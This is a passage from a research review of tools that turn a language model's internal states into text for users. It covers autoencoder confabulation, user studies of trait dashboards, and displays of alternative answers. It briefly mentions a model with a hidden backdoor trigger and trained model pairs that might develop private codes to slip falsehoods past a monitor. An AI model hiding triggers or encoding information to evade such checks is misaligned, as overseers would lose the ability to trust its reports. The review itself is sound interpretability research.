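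This advantage is real but narrow. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its information about the invented study may have come from its own parameters. Verbalizers that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. At least 85% of the investigations failed. An auditor can run the investigation again and compare the reports, whereas someone with a question about a loan would see only one description.

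### Invented details

The description that predicted "rabbit" also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. This is a confabulation, a plausible but false claim in a description of a model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

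The verbalizer was more reliable on themes than on details. Given a text on Korean history, it could correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but then name a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. When the team deleted individual claims, removing a true one made the reconstruction worse, on average, than removing a false one, but the results for single descriptions were too noisy to tell true claims from false ones.

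Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found worse results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had a judge model split each description into single claims and check each one against the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. The team also used the same recipe to train its own autoencoders on three open models. In these, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved, instead of staying flat. The two groups used different models and judges, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a current commercial chatbot.

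One of their examples uses a sentence that gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly described the sentence as being about a person's real name, but it gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The 76–93% figure overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because the judge checks claims against the text. A correct report that the model plans to write "rabbit" would probably count as unsupported, since the word is not there yet. A description can evidently carry a lot of accurate information even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. Another model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

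### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld propose an explanation for how this can happen. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from words that distinguish it from other activations, even if those words don't correctly explain what the activation does. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as reflecting a decision to soften bad news. The first half of that description is already enough to locate the activation roughly. Replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstruction, which may be very little. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its explanation is true.

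Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description altered what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit pointed the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation did only by putting it into the model and watching. Their reply seems right. On their account, a particular description can be true and an experiment can confirm it, but a high FVE is not enough to do so.

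The draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released reconstructor to score descriptions by how well they rebuilt the real activation. The activation's own description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. A human reader would be in a worse position to spot the false claim, because this test could check each description against the activation itself.

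Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed 1,517 specific claims in a released verbalizer's descriptions, one at a time, and checked whether the activation reconstructed from the description got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, since a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole description did little damage to the reconstructions, but hiding its content words made them much worse. The reconstructions seem to depend on the gist of a description, which would explain why themes are the part most likely to be right.

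A pair of models trained together could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings where the truth was known exactly. There is little sign of them so far in the full-size systems. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, the FVE dropped only slightly.

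### When the description repeats the input

An accurate description may still contain only information from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the model first, as activation oracles do. The researchers used questions from previous evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and added a comparison in which the answering model saw only the original text.

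| Target model | Patchscopes | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method beat the plain text on average, so a good score on these questions is no evidence of access to the model's internal state.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The verbalizers had not been trained on these facts and answered none of the questions correctly. In the reverse case, the verbalizer had learned the facts and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero here too, but the two methods gave the invented answer 12–50% of the time, depending on the question, because the answers came from what the verbalizer had learned and not from the target.

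The newer methods do somewhat better. On a similar test with invented biographies, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained open models answered about 5%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not readily report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for such descriptions to add.

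End users have the most reason to care whether changing the input would change the answer, because they wrote the input. A person who asks the savings question already knows that it mentions a student loan, but it would help them to know whether supplying the interest rate would change the advice. The prospects for telling them this are poor. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

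### Repairs

Between July and November 2026, researchers tried to make descriptions more truthful by changing the reward, the verbalizer's input and the model under study.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. With the ordinary loss, the best a reconstructor can do is aim at the average of all the activations that fit a description. If every activation has length 1 and μ is that average, the smallest possible expected loss is

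2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west cancel out, so μ is still zero and the loss stays at 2. The verbalizer is therefore not rewarded for a true and useful description. In the team's alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and the verbalizer is rewarded for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" shows that the activation points east.

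The share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support fell for all three models:

| Model | Autoencoder released by Anthropic | Same recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative as before, with fewer contradictions and unfinished sentences. But even in the best case, three in five claims had no support in the text.

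Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the main drawback was that the verbalizer detected artificially inserted concepts less often. The extra reward had to be brief, because applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. More ordinary training was not a remedy either. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds, but the descriptions later became worse at revealing how the model was solving a maths problem, although reconstruction kept improving. The judge also cannot verify claims about the model's reasoning, which users have no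 other way to check.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, alters the model under study by training it alongside small added classifiers that predict chosen pieces of content from its activations, which keeps that content easy to read. A fresh probe can then check a verbalizer's claims. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, against 82% without RECAP. When an adversary had rewritten the descriptions to hide their falsehoods, the figures were 95% with RECAP and 51% without it, which is no better than chance. Any harm to the model's predictions was within the noise.

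However, a new verbalizer trained on the altered model described the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time. The check also covers only content that someone selected before training, so it relies on the kind of fixed list that free text was supposed to replace. Only the company that trains a model can apply the method to it.

### Content that may have no words

Better training may not make everything in an activation describable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it cannot put into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

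Gurnee and colleagues state a broader thesis in the title of their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from research on consciousness and refers to a small amount of information that is available to many mental processes at once, while most processing remains separate and inaccessible. If language models work similarly, the part of a state that can be put into words is the part that many of the model's later computations share. A description could then cover the topic of a request or a plan for the reply but omit specialised processing that never enters the workspace.

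This would partly help users, since widely shared information is likely to matter to the answer. But an omission would be weak evidence that the model did not use the omitted information. If a description of the savings question did not mention gender, the model might still have used a gender cue in some narrow computation that the verbalizer could not describe. A probe for gender would therefore still be useful, even with a much better verbalizer.

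### Reading a description with nothing to check it against

Anthropic advises readers to look for themes instead of trusting single claims, and its researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully relying on them. For the Russian reply, they changed words in the prompt and searched the training data. End users never have such confirmation. Šekrst and Geld point out that it is hardest to get for the hidden aims and unspoken beliefs that the tool is meant to uncover.

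The user can check a description against the conversation and catch a false quotation or a wrong name. But suppose a description of the savings question included "loan at 7% interest" when the user never gave a rate. The chatbot may have silently assumed 7%, which would be the most useful thing the display could reveal, or the verbalizer may have made the number up. The user couldn't tell which from the display. Claims about motives are even harder to check, because the user can't tell from the conversation whether the chatbot "wanted to avoid responsibility".

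A designer could reduce the risk by describing several neighbouring tokens and showing only the themes that recur, without names, numbers or quotations. The researchers read the descriptions in a similar way, but this would require several long descriptions for one answer. It would also remove the 7% figure, whether or not the chatbot had assumed it.

Users can most safely treat a description as a suggestion for what to ask next. A user who sees "7%" can ask again with the true rate and compare the advice. The comparison is imperfect because the wording varies between attempts anyway, but the user gets an answer based on the right number even if the description was wrong.

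## What people did when shown a model's internal states

Only a few studies record how people respond when shown readings of a model's internal states. The most open-ended is a trial of TalkTuner, a dashboard by Chen and colleagues that displays a chatbot's internal representation of its user.

### The chatbot's picture of its user

The team recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers, who had all used chatbots before. Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, a chat window with the dashboard for another, and a chat window with the dashboard and its controls for the third. The controls let a participant set "male", for example, to 0% or 100% and have the chatbot rewrite its answer. Participants thought aloud as they worked and gave an interview at the end.

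After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight of the 19 participants expressed surprise that such a picture of them existed and that it was so accurate. They perhaps gave it too much credit, because one age category covered everyone from 18 to 64, the top education category was "college and beyond", and all the participants were adults with degrees. A dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more than 80% of the time. Across all turns, the readings were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

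Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. Seven worried about privacy, and some of them thought the information might be used for targeted advertising. One woman said she felt "a little offended" at not being understood, but she still preferred being able to see and adjust the chatbot's picture of her to having it hidden.

Most participants wanted to be able to correct the chatbot's picture of them. On seven-point scales, they rated their desire to see this picture at 6.1 on average and their desire for the controls at 6.0. They valued the controls most when the chatbot was wrong about them. Five said unprompted that clicking was easier than typing their details into a long prompt. But one pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to mark their own status as low.

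The controls also let people see how the chatbot would answer someone else, and nearly half the participants noticed biased responses this way. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, moved socioeconomic status toward "low", and got an eight-day itinerary. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and another asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking when it assumed she was a girl. These users compared single answers, which can differ by chance, and the changes they made were as artificial as those in the researchers' own tests. Still, with a plain chat window they would have had no reason to look for these differences, and the researchers had not expected the shortened trip.

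Ten participants based their trust in the chatbot on whether it judged them correctly. Trust grew when the dashboard described them accurately and often fell when they uncovered stereotypes. This makes sense for clothing advice, where the wrong gender leads to the wrong outfit, but less sense for the savings question, where the missing interest rate matters more than who the user is.

### A chart for people designing chatbots

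*Neural Transparency*, by Karny and colleagues, had a larger sample and a control group. They recruited 80 Americans through the site Prolific and asked each to write a system prompt for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic. Then 42 of them saw a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges whose lengths show the trait scores, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could revise the prompt.

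The predictions differed significantly from the model's scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyse. (No prompt produced a score for the sixteenth, "toxic".) People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. Still, for all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to get higher scores for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They were better at judging which prompts would score higher than at predicting the scores themselves.

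The level was hard to predict because participants could not know how extreme a chatbot had to be to score 1. The scores were also least accurate for some of the traits that matter most for safety. When the team checked them against prompts of known strength, the intended level explained less than 60% of the variation for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The finding that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits therefore partly reflects an unfamiliar and imperfect scale. Participants also made these predictions before the chart appeared and did not repeat them after the chat, so the study can't show whether the chart made anyone better at predicting.

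People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Yet those who had it wrote about as many versions of their prompt as those who didn't (1.64 and 1.58 on average), and their chatbots ended up with similar trait scores. One participant had asked for honesty in the prompt and noticed that the chart showed little weight on it. The chatbot then presented false information. The chart was useful in that case, but such cases did not noticeably change the averages.

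Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot. This is plausible because both groups were highly satisfied with the character they had made, so they had little reason to keep revising it.

The study's other main finding is that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for those who had not (p = 0.042, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the chart had no effect). This was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach the usual 5% threshold. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before the chat, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups.

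### Following the traits through a conversation

The same team's next study tested whether a display helps people judge how a chatbot behaves over a whole conversation. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 Americans, who each held two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. In one it was a helpful assistant, and in the other a bold character willing to role-play. Nobody saw any scores in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers divided people at random into three groups:

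- 81 saw only a list of trait definitions.
- 85 saw a static sunburst, computed from the system prompt before the conversation began.
- 80 saw a live display, which redrew the sunburst after every message, plotted a trait's history as a row of dots and flagged whichever trait had just changed most.

Participants rated the chatbot on six traits, from −10 to +10, after reading its system prompt and again after the conversation. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error against the model's trait scores:

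error = √( [(r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²] / 6 )

Here r is the person's rating of a trait and s is the model's score for it, so a perfect match gives zero.

People did poorly without a display. In the first conversation, their average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character. By this measure, people understood the chatbot less well after talking to it for ten minutes than they had after reading its instructions.

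In the second conversation, people with either display made smaller errors than people without one. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. Negative values mean that errors were smaller with the display.

| When people gave the rating | Score it was compared with | Displays against no display |
|---|---|---|
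| Before the chat | Score from the system prompt | d = −0.49 |
| After the chat | Score from the system prompt | d = −0.34 |
| After the chat | Score at the last turn | d = −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average score over all turns | d = −0.36 |

The main result, in the bottom row, is a modest effect. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The benefit came mostly from conversations with the role-play character, whose scores varied more.

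The live display also did better than the static one on this measure (d = −0.32, p = 0.037), but the difference was not significant when the researchers used the first or last score instead. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so a result this close to the significance threshold needs to be replicated.

By the end of the study, people without a display also rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, and they trusted it more. People with a display showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays curbed overconfidence. That may be right, but the rise in confidence was barely significant (p = 0.046), and a significant rise in one group alone does not show that the groups differed. The team's two studies also had conflicting results on trust. It was higher with the chart in the first study, but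 in the second it rose only among people without a display.

### An answer key taken from the display

A more basic problem with the main result is that the researchers counted people as accurate when their ratings matched the model's scores, which only some participants could see on the screen. Even if the bars had shown meaningless numbers, people who believed them would have matched them better than people who had never seen them.

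Some participants took their ratings from the display. One, who had the static chart, wrote that they "used the chart to guide ratings and compare behaviors". The largest improvement was in the ratings people made before the chat, when those with a display had the sunburst chart beside the rating form. The researchers treat that comparison mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the answer, because the display showed scores turn by turn and they had to judge the whole conversation. They needed to combine what they had seen into an overall impression. This account fits the finding that people with the live display were not significantly better than the static group at matching the last score. They should have had a clear advantage if they had just copied the last thing on the screen.

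The reply rules out the simplest kind of copying, but it doesn't show that people understood the chatbot better. The live display drew a row of dots, and someone could estimate their average without reading the conversation. The instructions were also vaguer than the reply implies. They told participants to "rate the activation level" of each trait now that they had observed the conversation, but didn't specify whether to rate its beginning, its end or its average. "Activation level" is what the display measures, and people without a display had to guess what the term meant.

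People also learn the scale from a display. An empathy score of zero need not mean neutral, and nobody could know that from the trait definitions alone. A participant who judged all six traits correctly relative to one another but placed each 0.5 too high would have an error of 0.5, not far below the averages from the first conversation. Seeing the sunburst would remove much of this error without teaching them anything new about how the chatbot behaves.

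A follow-up study could separate these explanations by showing some participants the scores from a different conversation. If their ratings moved toward the wrong scores, they were following what the screen showed. Researchers could also ask participants to predict the chatbot's next reply, which would test how well they understood its behaviour without using trait scores.

### Participant 224

One participant's conversation can support either view of the scores. Participant 224 had the live display and asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. They looked at the display but did not rely on it, saying they could tell from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. They described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the model's empathy score was negative on every turn,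 averaging −0.38 and falling to −0.64 on the sixth turn, when the interface flagged the change.

Karny and colleagues present this as a mistake that the display could have prevented. They argue that a model's internal state can differ from the tone of its replies. For example, they say a model might go along with a user's bias at the expense of accuracy without the text revealing it. On this view, participant 224 mistook friendly wording for empathy and ignored the evidence against it.

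It is also possible that participant 224 was right and the score was wrong. The participant had read the replies, which the researchers agree seemed supportive, whereas the software used only one activation from before each reply began. The score may partly reflect the topic, since a practical question about finding work as a narrator could put the model in a businesslike state even if its reply is kind.

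Two other conversations hint at this. When participant 146 changed the subject to personal finance, the empathy score dropped to −0.65 and stayed low for the next nine turns. The score averaged −0.46 for participant 229, who asked about politics and retirement savings. Someone who asked the savings question might see "unempathetic" on the screen mainly because they asked about money.

Participant 146 also provides the best evidence for the score. They saw only the static chart, which showed mild empathy throughout, but they found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. This rating, which they based on the replies alone, agreed with the live score they could not see.

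The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different ways of using the display, so they cannot show which reading is more often correct. Independent readers could rate the chatbot's replies in all 246 of the second conversations, without seeing the scores, to find out how often their ratings and the scores disagree. Even then, a hidden lack of empathy would matter to participant 224 only if it affected something such as the quality of the advice or the tone of later replies.

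### Letting people run their own experiments

Lincroft and colleagues avoided this circularity by testing people on facts about language models instead of on the numbers they had seen. Their 61 participants had no formal background in AI. The team assigned 32 to PatchLens, its browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching, and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on the parts of a small language model. After a guided tutorial, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions, for example about what information a model has available when it writes.

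PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. Transformer Explainer could therefore have a real advantage or none, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. One question used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had introduced, and leaving it out shrinks the gap to 0.91 questions. Since nobody took the test beforehand and both groups used a tool, the study can't show how much either group learned.

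PatchLens users scored lower on the test than Transformer Explainer users but rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 against 3.30 out of 5, though the difference in ratings is small enough to be due to chance. They also found the session less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 against 8. They complained mostly about operating the interface, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon.

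The groups differed most in what they tried. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Many adapted the exercises to their own interests. After an exercise showing that the model has access only to its prompt, one participant typed, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This kind of curiosity would help someone check a chatbot's advice. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggested that people write their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already filled in. The difference may therefore come more from the tutorials than from the chance to see a model's internal states.

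In an earlier workshop run by the team, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One tried a "roses are red" verse and saw near-rhyming fragments in the middle layers before the final rhyme. But the students couldn't work out whether their findings would hold for other prompts, and several wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed.

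Some students also left less sure of themselves, especially those who had been most confident at the start. One, who had a background in computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work." Lincroft and colleagues regard this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA, a tool that tries to spare users the work of interpreting analyses of a model's internals by placing a summary written by a second model beside each one. They tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of three analyses. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students got 100%, which the researchers take as a sign that the tool made the analyses easier to understand.

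The scores were so close to the maximum, though, that the questions could hardly have revealed a gap between novices and experts. The questions may also have been easy, since no one was tested on them without the tool. The summaries were not always accurate. In a separate automated check, 9 of 68 claims about one type of heatmap failed.

### Decisions, long-term use and stronger models

Participant 146 asked whether it was always a good idea to put the maximum into an IRA, an American retirement account. The researchers recorded how empathetic the chatbot was, but did not assess whether its advice was sound or whether the participant would have acted on it.

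None of these studies measured whether a display led to better decisions or protected anyone from harm. Karny and colleagues argue that people who judge a chatbot's traits well are better placed to notice harmful behaviour and resist it. This is reasonable, but people who understand a model better do not always use it better. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works did not stop people from adopting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often.

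The studies were also short. The PatchLens session took about an hour, and the two conversations in the multi-turn study lasted 20 minutes in total. Some of the dangers that motivate these displays, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, develop over weeks or months. Over that time, people might get better at reading a display, stop looking at it once the novelty wears off, or rely on it too much.

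All the studies used open models. The trait studies used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the studies had 70 billion. Karny and colleagues caution that their trait directions, and possibly their findings about users, apply only to the model they tested. It is unknown whether people would respond the same way to readings from a frontier model, whose replies may give them less reason to look for problems.

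A trial using the savings question could at least measure decisions. Researchers could give each participant an imaginary $8,000 and a loan whose interest rate they had to look up. The chatbot would give sound advice to some participants and poor advice to others, and half of each group would see a display. Researchers could then count how many people checked the rate and how many made the better choice.

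## Showing the answers a model could have given but did not

The trial sketched above would give each participant one piece of advice, but the model might give different advice if it answered the same question again. An excluded alternative is an answer or action the model could have produced for the same request but did not.

The word "alternative" can mean three things. It can mean any text to which the model gave some probability. It can also mean an option that the model represented internally and then dropped, which the planned rhyme described earlier suggests is possible, or one that it wrote down in its reasoning text and rejected, such as "They could invest, but the loan comes first". Finding dropped options requires the error-prone readouts described in earlier sections, and rejected options are available only where the model happened to write them down. Only probabilities are available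 for every answer, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, a 9% chance of "it depends" does not mean that the model weighed that answer and decided against it.

### Probabilities for the next word

Suppose the user wants a one-word verdict on the savings question, and the model gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to "pay", "invest" and "it depends" (treated here as one token). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%; at 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and 2%. A common summary of the spread is the entropy,

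H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. It falls from 1.2 bits to 0.64 between the two settings. A display could therefore nearly halve the apparent uncertainty without any change in the model's scores.

The probabilities also belong to tokens, and different tokens can mean the same thing. If "Invest" had 35%, "Pay" 30% and "Repay" 22%, a ranked list would put "Invest" first, although paying off the loan had 52% in total. A single token can also begin different answers, as "Start" could begin advice to start investing or to start with the debt. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning by Farquhar and others against confusing a model's uncertainty about meaning with its uncertainty about exact wording.

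The usual display for long answers is a heatmap over the text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compares uncertainty displays at several levels of detail, describes one version. The software drops punctuation, averages the log probabilities of the tokens in each word, and computes

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Darker red marks higher uncertainty. Users can hover over a word to see its value, or set a threshold to highlight only the least certain words. The averaging stops long words from looking uncertain merely because they have more tokens, but it can understate uncertainty. If the three tokens of a word had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the display would show an uncertainty of 26%, even though the model would produce that exact word only 41% of the time.

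The clearest test of whether such highlighting helps anyone comes from programming. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed code written by OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer had up to ten minutes per task and did one with plain code, one with the low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that a programmer would probably need to change.

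| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit on any measure. Highlighting likely edits let people work significantly faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did, but its speed advantage over plain code was marginal. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

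A token can be improbable without being wrong. A new variable, for example, can have dozens of good names, so each name has a low probability. In one task, the programmer only had to delete an extra "0" to pass the tests. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the other system marked only the "0".

Vasconcelos and colleagues built that other system by having six programmers each correct the same three pieces of code, then highlighting whatever at least four of them had changed. A chatbot has no such corrections for its answer to a new savings question. The study gives good reason to highlight what the reader needs to check, but it doesn't show how to find that in an unfamiliar answer. Its participants also preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting.

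Entropy can be more useful for factual questions. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) reports that entropy flags wrong answers much better when a question needs little or no reasoning, because it mainly reveals missing knowledge. It also worked better for Qwen-72B than for Mistral. Entropy is weaker for advice about a loan, which requires weighing one thing against another.

### Sampling many answers and grouping them

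A more direct way to see the alternatives is to run the model many times on the same request. This needs no access to probabilities, which some providers restrict, and it produces whole answers that a user can read. The difficulty is that rare answers take many attempts to find. If an answer has probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, 20 samples have a 36% chance of not including it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 samples.

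Few people look at that many outputs. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, and found that they often sampled five to ten outputs to see the range. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. Before models were available through programming interfaces, one interviewee had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts in ChatGPT by hand hundreds of times.

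The software then has to group the sampled answers by meaning. One common rule puts two answers together if each implies the other. "Clear the loan first" and "Pay off your student debt before investing" would go in the same group, and the display could show each group's size and one example from it. If 12 of 20 answers to the savings question recommended paying off the loan, five recommended investing and three asked for the interest rate, the user would see 60%, 25% and 15%. These figures are rough, because a count of 12 in 20 samples is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

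The rule works well for short factual answers and badly for advice. Two replies might both recommend paying off the loan, one after setting aside $3,000 for emergencies and the other straight away. Neither implies the other, so applying the rule strictly could put nearly every reply in its own group. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues met the same problem with stories whose plots differed but which all featured a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. "Is that similar?" she asked. Text has no agreed unit of variation, so the designer has to choose one. For the savings question, it would be sensible to group replies by what the user would do with the money, although this hides other differences, such as how urgently each reply warns about debt.

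### Where the answers diverge

Groups show which answers are possible, but not where the model's reply began to favor one of them. The simplest way to find that point is to compare two samples from the beginning and mark the first token that differs. In the example at the start of the report, the differing tokens would be "Start" and "What", and a user could click on the one shown to see the reply that began with the other.

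However, the first difference between replies is often trivial. One may begin "Paying off" and another "You should pay off", though both recommend the same thing. A better method is to cut the reply at each token, sample new continuations from there, and count how many recommend paying off the loan. If the share were 60% after "With $8,000," and 95% after "With $8,000, the guaranteed", the word "guaranteed" would be the turning point. This method takes a lot of computation, since sampling 20 continuations from each token of a 200-token answer requires 4,000 runs of the model.

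Low probability alone is not enough to identify the choices that matter. In the code that Vasconcelos and colleagues studied, improbable tokens tended to appear where an important sequence began or ended, such as the start of a loop. The code could have continued in several ways at those places, but many of those choices had no bearing on whether it worked.

GROVE, a tool by Reif and colleagues, shows the differences among many answers at once. It draws each answer as a path through a graph of words and merges the paths where answers overlap. Shared wording appears as one thick path that splits where the answers differ and rejoins where they match again. The design suits short texts with a similar structure, such as the one-paragraph biographies in their examples, but pages of financial advice would produce a tangled graph.

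### What people make of several answers

Showing people alternative answers changes how they respond to a model, but not entirely for the better. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's output and answered three questions. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants were not allowed to search for information.

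People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. "You can't trust it to give you a real answer," one wrote. Raw comprehension scores were similar with and without conflict, but conflict raised scores after the analysis adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

"Comprehension" is an imprecise name for this measure, because the score partly reflects whether people ended up with the true answer, which also depends on whether they believed the AI. For example, someone who read only the passage about Germany, understood it perfectly and answered "Germany" got the main question wrong.

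The table combines Lee and colleagues' figures for people whose first answer differed from the AI's. It shows how many of them adopted the AI's answer, or the majority answer where three passages disagreed.

| Passages | AI's answer correct | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three that disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

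When nothing contradicted the AI, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer abandoned it for the wrong one. Fewer did so when answers conflicted, but people also became almost as reluctant to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. The groups are small, but the results suggest that conflicting answers made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right from wrong. This may be because they could not check anything. The same doubt might be more useful to someone with a student loan, who can look up the rate.

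The gain in comprehension was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Three passages always have a majority, and some people simply followed it; one was confident "because Germany came out twice". Two conflicting passages have no majority, but a chatbot that always showed two rival answers would mislead users in another way. If a model recommends paying off the loan 95% of the time, showing that advice beside its rarest alternative makes the two look equally well supported. Adding the percentages would correct that impression but would presumably lead some users to follow the majority again.

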